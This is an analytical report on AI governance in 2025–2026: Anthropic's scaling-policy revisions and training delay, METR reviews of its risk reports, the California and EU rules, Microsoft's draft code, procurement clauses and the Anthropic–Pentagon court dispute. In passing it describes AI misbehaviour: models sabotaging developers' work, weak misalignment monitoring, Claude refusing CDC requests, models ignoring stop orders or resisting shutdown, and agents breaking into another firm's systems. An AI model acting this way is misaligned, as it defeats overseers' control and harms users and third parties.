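The policy clearly influenced this launch, because it already set out what staff should build when the test results came in. According to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of a company post, Anthropic credits the policy with helping it develop stronger safeguards. But Anthropic released the model, so the launch is not evidence that the policy could have stopped the company from releasing a product.

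OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. It treated ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" biological capability and switched on the matching safeguards as a precaution. Both companies added protection because they were unsure, which is how a threshold should work. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, gives an unanswered question the lowest score.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch for which it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company reasoned that the main danger was many people misusing a model without safeguards, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by one of the few employees able to steal a model.

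That account of the threat is plausible, but Anthropic changed the standard at a bad time. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had corrected a mistake or lowered the standard to one it could meet. A company can avoid that doubt by applying any looser standard only to the model after next.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses as safeguards, according to a security blog's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company raised its rating of the weapons risk as a result. A policy that checks safeguards only at launch would miss a fault like this. Anthropic's current policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, so the public has some chance of learning about future faults.

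### How the promise to pause was replaced

Under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, recounts. Several revisions followed:

| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
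| 15 October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed tests or sixfold safety margin | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing, and nobody could yet calculate a precise margin |
| 31 March 2025 | New thresholds added; promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 14 May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Theft by insiders was not the main route to harm |
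| 24 February 2026 | General promise to hold back replaced by company plans, advice to the industry and conditional promises | One company cannot keep overall risk low by itself |
| 8 July 2026 | Threshold for automated research revised; full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | The threshold was hard to define, and a growing company had more secrets to protect |

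Some of these changes fixed problems. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving the tests, and careful testing twice a year is probably more useful than rushed testing every quarter. The policy also became stricter in places. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval.

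The February 2026 rewrite was a much bigger change. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, because if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

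Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept a duty to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
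- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

A close race in which some competitors are careless meets neither condition. Companies are under the most pressure to cut corners in such a race, and the old promise would have mattered most there. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals, and admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to do so.

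Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed the rewrite among the ways the company had fallen short, because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei has a good case against promising an open-ended halt, which could remove a careful company from the field and change little else. But Anthropic could have kept a limited promise, such as holding back any model with inadequate safeguards for up to two months, whatever its rivals did.

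In return for the weaker promise, the public got more information. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months and commission a yearly outside check on whether it has followed the policy's procedures. It also publishes safety goals with target dates and grades itself on them. These duties make it easier to find out that a model is risky, but they don't oblige anyone to stop it.

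### Whether a rule required the 2026 delay

In November 2026, the policy faced a serious test over its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company can reach this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of AI grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

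In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In the policy's example, that would mean growth of about 76 times instead of 81, a difference probably too small to measure reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

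On 10 November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It disclosed the decision in an amendment to its share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated a day earlier and said that the model itself did not appear to meet the threshold.

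Twenty days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws to slow the most advanced AI development and described steps Anthropic had already taken. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay, according to the announcement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic also paused general releases of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

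The written policy does not appear to have required the training delay. Once Anthropic meets the automated-research threshold, it plans to:

- run ambitious research projects on security;
- keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development;
- assess its models' alignment systematically;
- get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish risk reports on all of this, with an outside review.

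These plans do not include a halt to training. Anthropic graded itself as having finished its main jailbreak-testing goal on 6 October, almost three months before the target date, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

The two conditional duties to delay also seem not to have applied. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which seems inconsistent with clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. The announcement did not claim that all of Anthropic's competitors had strong safety measures. It said the company had recently decided to require a higher standard than it had met so far. Amodei called Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral".

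The release pause is closer to Anthropic's promise in the policy to keep classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. If a new model could get past them, Anthropic would have to improve them or break that promise. But Amodei presented the company's measures as voluntary steps towards the laws he was proposing, not as the result of a threshold. The policy allowed Anthropic to pause, as it had made explicit in April 2026, but did not require it to.

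The previous version of Anthropic's policy might well have required a delay. It set a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI development and committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic had reached the same conclusion in November under those rules, it would have had to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. It had removed that commitment less than nine months earlier.

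The delay is still good evidence that a company can act on safety without a rule requiring it, even at some disadvantage to itself. Amodei described six weeks as very substantial in such a close race. But the delay may do little to reduce the wider danger. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

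Anthropic can also end either measure at any time. To turn the training delay into a rule, it would have to publish the security and alignment standard the next model must meet, and let someone outside management confirm that the model meets it. The delay also weakens the argument for dropping the old promise, since Anthropic evidently can delay training for six weeks without waiting for its rivals.

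### Scoring companies on public evidence

Outsiders have checked companies' promises mainly by scoring what the companies publish and by examining private evidence. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models before release and protecting the models' weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

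The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54% (16 × 17 ÷ 5).

The study is better evidence of whether the public can verify companies' promises than of whether companies guarded their weights. The public mostly could not verify the promises about security, but some companies that scored zero may have had good security and kept quiet about it, since publishing every detail would help thieves. The researchers recommended that companies which make public commitments also disclose how they meet them, in a form others can verify. A company could do this without revealing its defences by having an independent security firm test them and publish whether they met a named standard.

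### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR had access to evidence that the scoring study lacked. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports differed in how much the evaluators could see and how far Anthropic controlled what they published:

| Subject and date of review | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report (published May 2026) | The report and some private material | Not stated in the summary | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that risk was very low |
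| Misalignment, August report (20 October 2026) | The internal report only | Could veto or redact; did neither | Risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited |
| Automated research, August report (5 November 2026) | The private report and extensive other data | Could redact private information | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dealt with the risk that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend and sabotage their work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had used a chain of eight claims to argue that this risk was low. The first was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, and another was that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely.

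Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with the overall rating, but mainly because of what the models could not yet do. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

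The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. If a model is safe because it lacks an ability, the next model may have that ability and be unsafe, and an executive who sees only the earlier rating could approve the new model on an argument that no longer holds. A company should state which missing ability its argument depends on, and treat the rating as expired when a new model gains that ability.

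The review was light because the three evaluators worked only from the internal report. They could criticise Anthropic's reasoning but not verify most of the facts behind it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, but a reviewer who needs permission to publish may be more cautious from the start.

The November work went deeper but left the public with less evidence to examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is legitimate, especially for a company trying to slow the AI race, but readers have to trust METR's judgement where they cannot check the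 evidence.

METR cannot block a model. Its influence comes from publishing disagreements, and one case hints that this may matter. Five days after METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the research threshold, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. But the company had already warned investors that this might happen imminently, and it gave different grounds for its announcement, so METR's review may have made no difference.

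Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The company defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the automated-research threshold. In November, it said that the company had met the threshold but that its newest model apparently had not, so it could argue that the requirement did not yet apply. Anthropic could remove the doubt by requiring the review from the date of that announcement.

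### When the law holds a company to its own framework

California and the European Union have given companies' frameworks some legal force. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If a company breaks its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

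Under SB 53, a company still writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it promises to test every model for cyberattack skills, it has to do so, but if it promises only to "consider" such tests, it has committed to very little.

Anthropic was the first major company to publish its plan for complying with California's SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company states "remains our voluntary safety policy". The conditional promises to delay are in that policy, so breaking them would not automatically breach the framework that SB 53 enforces.

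Calvin objected that the compliance framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. Amodei again defended the arrangement on grounds of flexibility. The law gives companies a reason to promise less, because they risk a fine for every broken promise. Keeping two documents lets a company publish ambitious goals without that risk, but readers can easily mistake those goals for enforceable commitments. A legislature could address this by specifying in more detail what the enforceable document must contain.

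Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute. They must also assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. Anthropic has said that the frameworks the code requires are mandatory and build on Anthropic's own policy.

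The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Companies that sign the voluntary code use it to show that they meet these duties, and those that refuse must show it another way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

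As of early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission appears to have publicly fined a company for breaking its own framework. The Commission had only had the power to impose fines for four months. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems during a security test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). Because that case concerns an actual break-in, it may not settle whether the state would act against a company that skipped a promised test if no harm followed.

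### Microsoft's undecided code

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task if it can only complete it by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intended a revised version to guide development from 2027.

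The draft code describes how a model should behave but doesn't set rules for releasing it. A model that resists shutdown would violate the code, but Microsoft would not have to withhold it unless another rule required it to. Publishing a final version, or even training a model on it, would be only partial evidence of adoption, because the training can fail and Microsoft might release the model anyway.

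Stronger evidence would be a release rule that sets a test and a limit and names an official who must refuse any model that exceeds the limit. For instance, Microsoft could give a model 3,000 varied tasks, order it to stop partway through each one, and refuse to release it if it ever carried on. A model that ignores one stop order in 500 would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing (0.998 to the power of 3,000). With 1,000 tasks, it would pass about 14% of the time. The tasks would have to resemble ordinary work closely enough that the model could not easily tell it was being tested.

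Outsiders could then look for three things during 2027: the test results in the documents released with each new model, an independent evaluator's attempt to repeat them, and a record of any model that Microsoft delayed or retrained after it failed the tests. The last would be the most convincing, because it would mean the company had put its code ahead of a launch date.

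## Putting the requirement into the contract

A government that buys AI can make an ethical requirement enforceable by writing it into the contract. A company can rewrite its own release policy or code of conduct alone, but it needs the buyer's agreement to change a contract. American auditors have found that officials often bought AI without the terms they needed to hold suppliers to account. When the Pentagon ordered a firm requirement into all its AI contracts in January 2026, it required suppliers to allow any lawful use rather than to meet an ethical standard. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on use, and the resulting court cases were still going on in November.

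### What each part of a clause does

Suppose the ministry that is buying drone-video software wants it to be "reliable" and worries most about attacks on ambulances. Its invitation to bidders and its contract could include these five sentences:

"The ministry will award 30 of 100 points for accuracy on footage that bidders have not seen. The supplier will deliver a list of known errors with every version of the software. The ministry will accept a version only if it mistakes at most 10 of 1,000 ambulances for military vehicles. The ministry's inspectors may examine the supplier's test records on five days' notice. If a version in use fails a repeat of the test, the ministry will switch it off and pay no fee until a version passes."

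| Part | Where it appears | What it gives the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation criterion | Points for accuracy | A reason to pick the more careful bidder while several are still competing |
| Deliverable | List of known errors | A document that the supplier owes, so that failing to send it is a breach |
| Acceptance test | At most 10 errors in 1,000 | Grounds for refusing the software |
| Audit right | Inspection of test records | A way to find errors that the supplier left off the list |
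| Remedy | No use and no fee | A loss for the supplier that lasts until it fixes the fault |

The evaluation criterion belongs in the invitation to tender because it decides who wins. Once the contract is signed, the supplier owes only what it contains, so the ministry should copy into it any promise that earned the bid points. The deliverable is the easiest part to satisfy without improving the system. The Australian assurance plan would have been a deliverable, and a contractor could have handed over a well-written plan for a poor system.

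The size of the remedy also matters, because a supplier may ignore a fault if the penalty is smaller than the cost of repair. Suppose the software costs $200,000 a month, the contract has two years left, and a fault would cost the supplier $600,000 to repair. If the ministry could deduct only 5% of the fee, ignoring the fault would cost the supplier $240,000 over the rest of the contract, which is $360,000 less than repairing it. If the ministry could stop paying the fee altogether, the supplier would lose $600,000 in three months and would have good reason to start repairs at once.

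The ministry also has to be able to manage without the software. If soldiers depend on it every day and have no substitute, officials will be reluctant to switch it off, and the supplier will know that. Keeping an older version that passed the test, or a second supplier under a small contract, makes the threat to switch off the software believable.

### Model clauses and where buyers have used them

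The Defense Innovation Unit, whose worksheets later went into the Pentagon's toolkit, published guidelines in November 2021 for the companies that build its prototypes. The guidelines cover planning, development and deployment. Before development starts, the team has to define the task, set a benchmark for success, establish who owns the data, identify who could be harmed and name the official accountable for the project. It also needs a way to return to the previous system if the new one fails.

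Those questions come early enough to affect what goes into a contract. The unit reported using the guidelines on projects in predictive health, underwater autonomy, predictive maintenance and supply chain analysis. But no public record appears to identify a contract that the guidelines changed or stopped. The unit may have dropped some ideas before choosing a supplier, which would leave little trace.

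Local governments have written their own terms. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly American public agencies led by the city of San José (unrelated to the research group GovAI), offers a fact sheet and a standard agreement. Suppliers use the fact sheet to describe their system's purpose, training data, performance and limitations. The agreement contains contract terms that an agency can attach to a purchase. In the best-documented use, San José asks suppliers for the fact sheet when it reviews AI products.

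On its own, the fact sheet is only a disclosure. A supplier that admits to poor accuracy for some accents has filled it in correctly, and the city can still buy the product. The fact sheet becomes more useful if the city makes the answers part of the contract, because a false answer is then a breach.

The European Union's model clauses grew out of terms that Amsterdam had written for its own purchases. A first version appeared in 2023 and a revised one in 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The full set requires the supplier to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and submit to audits. Buyers specify the system's intended purpose and the accuracy it must reach.

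The EU clauses are voluntary, and there appears to be no public count of the contracts that contain them. They save a small town the cost of hiring a specialist lawyer, but they don't specify what accuracy it should demand. A buyer that leaves the required accuracy vague will have the same trouble the Australian method had with its undefined threshold.

### What auditors found in American purchases

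The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI, although many of its organisations were already buying it. The department planned to issue some but had no timeline. The Army, Navy and Air Force had no guidance of their own either, and their officials thought it would help.

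GAO recommended that the Pentagon's AI office write department-wide guidance and that each of the three services then adapt it. The office and the services all agreed. By May 2025 the office had published a strategy for adopting AI and drafted a decision aid, which was under internal review, so GAO rated its recommendation to the office as partly addressed.

The other three recommendations were still open in GAO's most recent notes, dated November 2024 to March 2025. The services were waiting for the AI office, which had taken more than two years to get a charter. The Navy had promised to update its guidance within 90 days of the office issuing its strategy, and the Air Force expected to finish by January 2026. Several of the Navy's buying organisations had started drafting their own policies in the meantime.

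Some of the effects appear in a later GAO review, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), which covered 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Pentagon. GAO examined 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials in charge. The 13 cases are not a representative sample, and the review focused more on good purchasing than on ethics. But an ethical requirement needs the same contract terms as any other requirement, so the gaps GAO found matter here too.

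Project Maven, the programme that Google left in 2018, now helps analysts find possible targets in images. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon at first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get the technology quickly. They then found that they could not hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliverables, because the contracts did not spell out what the suppliers owed.

Maven's officials responded by writing more requirements into each round of contracts, and were adding measures of model performance before awarding the next round. They also gave small contracts to several suppliers and tested the results before committing to larger purchases. So an agency can tighten its terms as it learns, provided it signs short contracts and can still change suppliers.

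The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was less able to do this. It wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one, which did not let it require the supplier to run tests after the award. For a second tool, which assessed damage from aerial images, FEMA failed to obtain the data rights it needed to share results with other agencies.

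FEMA's staff also noticed that the damage tool did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling. They told the supplier but kept no record, so a colleague using the same contract after another disaster might not have known about the problem. FEMA renewed the contract for 12 months. By February 2026 it had retired both tools.

The officials had understandable reasons to hurry. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, which is a long time in AI. Agencies could avoid much of this conflict between speed and good terms by writing testing rights into the general contracts under which they place quick orders. If its general contract had included them, FEMA would have had those rights from the first day.

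In April 2025 guidance to agencies, the White House's Office of Management and Budget called for contract terms on testing, privacy and data, and recommended testing AI both before and after the award. For independent evaluations, agencies should use data that the supplier cannot see and that resembles what the system will process in use, which is why the ministry's clause uses unseen footage.

None of the four agencies required staff to record what they had learned from AI purchases, including which contract clauses worked. Officials at every agency GAO spoke to said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. The four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting these lessons.

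Buyers in the review did turn products down, but the published reasons were cost and performance. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for about $300,000 per vehicle per year. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in survey answers because the improvement was too small to justify the expense. An official who could show that an unfair or unreliable system also fails a performance term in the contract would have grounds for rejecting it that agencies already act on.

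### The "any lawful use" order

On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that was mostly about faster adoption. In it, he gave the department's purchasing chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. Under that wording, a supplier cannot forbid a use that the law allows. He also made "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI and told the AI office to set benchmarks for it within 90 days.

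The "any lawful use" order is drafted in far more binding terms than the Pentagon's ethical principles. It named an official, set a deadline and applied to every AI contract. The principles had been in force for almost six years without a comparable department-wide order to write them into contracts.

The department's argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces fight. Congress can pass laws against a use it dislikes, and courts can enforce them, but voters cannot remove a software company's executives. A commander also needs to know before an operation whether the software will do its job. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that operational uncertainty follows when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. (Thayer had also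 filed a brief supporting the department in court.)

Critics object that the wording moves the job of managing risk from the supplier to the government while retirements, buyouts and layoffs are removing the staff who would do it. The law may also permit a use for which the software is not good enough. A supplier that forbids a use may know about a weakness that the buyer has not found. To address this, the department could ask suppliers to list uses for which they consider the product unreliable, and require a named official to approve any of those uses in writing.

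The objectivity requirement has a sensible purpose, since a planner who asks a model about likely casualties needs an accurate answer, whatever its developers' politics. The criticism is that the strategy gave contracting officers no method for judging whether a model is objective, so a losing bidder would have good grounds to complain. A narrower criterion, such as the share of factual questions with documented sources that a model answers correctly, would address much of the concern and be easier to defend.

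### Anthropic's two restrictions

The order led to a confrontation with Anthropic, an existing supplier to the department. Most of the facts come from an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and held one of the July 2025 agreements worth up to $200 million.

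The usage policy for the department was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

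Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, gave a different account of how the restrictions would work. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. In a later memo, he described this as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond the usage policy. Still, a commander could reasonably object if getting an exception depended on reaching someone at the company in real time.

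At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. On 26 February, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

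On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though some had up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even in work unrelated to the military. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws.

Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The Pentagon had never publicly applied the older of the two laws to any company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Even so, on 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote that the two sides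 were "very close here".

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation while the case went on, and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation, then upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

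| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, on federal information technology |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| View of Claude's restrictions | The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means | Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and some had blocked government tasks |
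| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
| Procedure | Unlawful, without a proper hearing beforehand | Lawful, with prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Anthropic won | The exclusion stands |

The difference between the laws explains part of the courts' disagreement. The older law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The newer one covers any person who might "otherwise manipulate" how a product works, so it is easier to apply to an American company that builds limits into its software. But the courts also disagreed about the department's motive, which the laws' wording doesn't explain.

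Lin and the appeals court also read two incidents differently. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin pointed out that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The second incident began when an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin noted that Amodei had confirmed to the department that Anthropic had no objection, but the appeals court thought the episode had left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

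Lin's reasoning is stronger on whether Anthropic could interfere with an operation. Anthropic said it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government offered no evidence against this, and during the case its lawyers moved away from claiming that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model and argued that it might supply a sabotaged update. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss the sabotage.

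The appeals court's stronger point is about refusals that come from training. No set of tests can cover every request a soldier might make, and a model that unexpectedly refuses during an operation could get people killed, even if the contract permits the request. Reuters, in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A buyer is entitled to avoid that risk, but it is less clear that the department needed a formal finding of national security risk to do so, when it could have bought from another company.

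*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority said weighing such risks is up to the president and the secretary of war. Lin had also accepted that the department may choose its own supplier. But she called the broader measures "illegal and baseless" and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties.

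After the September ruling, the department could still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling did not revive the wider boycott. The exclusion may still affect contractors' other work, because a contractor may find it simpler to use one AI supplier for everything. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, lists dropping Anthropic's products entirely among the options that contractors should assess.

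On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

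### How far a supplier can restrict a government

Anthropic's usage policy gave it the right to refuse a sale on the department's terms, which it did. The policy gave Anthropic much less control over how the department used a model after receiving it. Lin described the policy as "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the department used Claude. If the department had broken the rule in secret, Anthropic would probably have found out only from a leak. Microsoft, which hosted the Israeli military unit's services, could at least switch them off once it learned how the unit was using them.

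Refusing can also cost a supplier far more than the contract is worth. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they all took effect. That is at least ten times the $200 million maximum value of its agreement. A smaller company with the same objections might have signed. In its rehearing request, Anthropic argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. That risk remains while the ruling stands, although the court relied partly on restrictions inside the model and might treat a supplier differently if its restrictions appeared only in the contract.

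A supplier's refusal also covers only its own product. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safety measures in that agreement as "safety theater" in a memo to staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

A government willing to accept limits could write them so that they avoid the dispute over who controls an operation. The contract might say: "The ministry will not use the software to select and attack a target without a person's approval. If the parties disagree about whether this rule covers an operation, the ministry's chief lawyer will decide within 24 hours, and the supplier will keep the service running. The ministry will report each decision to the parliamentary defence committee within 30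 days. The supplier may end the contract on 180 days' notice."

Under this clause, no commander would have to call the supplier, and the supplier could leave if it thought the ministry was abusing the rule. The committee would learn of disputes that would otherwise stay secret. Under the January order, the Pentagon could not agree to such a clause if the law allows the use in question. Even a ministry that did agree would be limited only in how it used that one product, and could still buy software for autonomous attacks from another company.

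## Keeping the rule in force: waivers, new leaders and statute

A contract term covers a single purchase, so a government that wants every new weapon to pass the same check needs a standing rule. That rule has to stay in force when officials are impatient and when leaders change. The United States has had such a rule for autonomous weapons since 2012. Unlike the Pentagon's ethical principles, Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve such a weapon and the two points at which they must approve it.

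But the directive is department policy, so the department's leaders can waive or rewrite it. In January 2026 the secretary of war ordered the creation of a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. In June the president ordered a rewrite of the directive within 90 days, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. Congress has required the department to report waivers and changes but has not limited them.

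### Which weapons need senior approval

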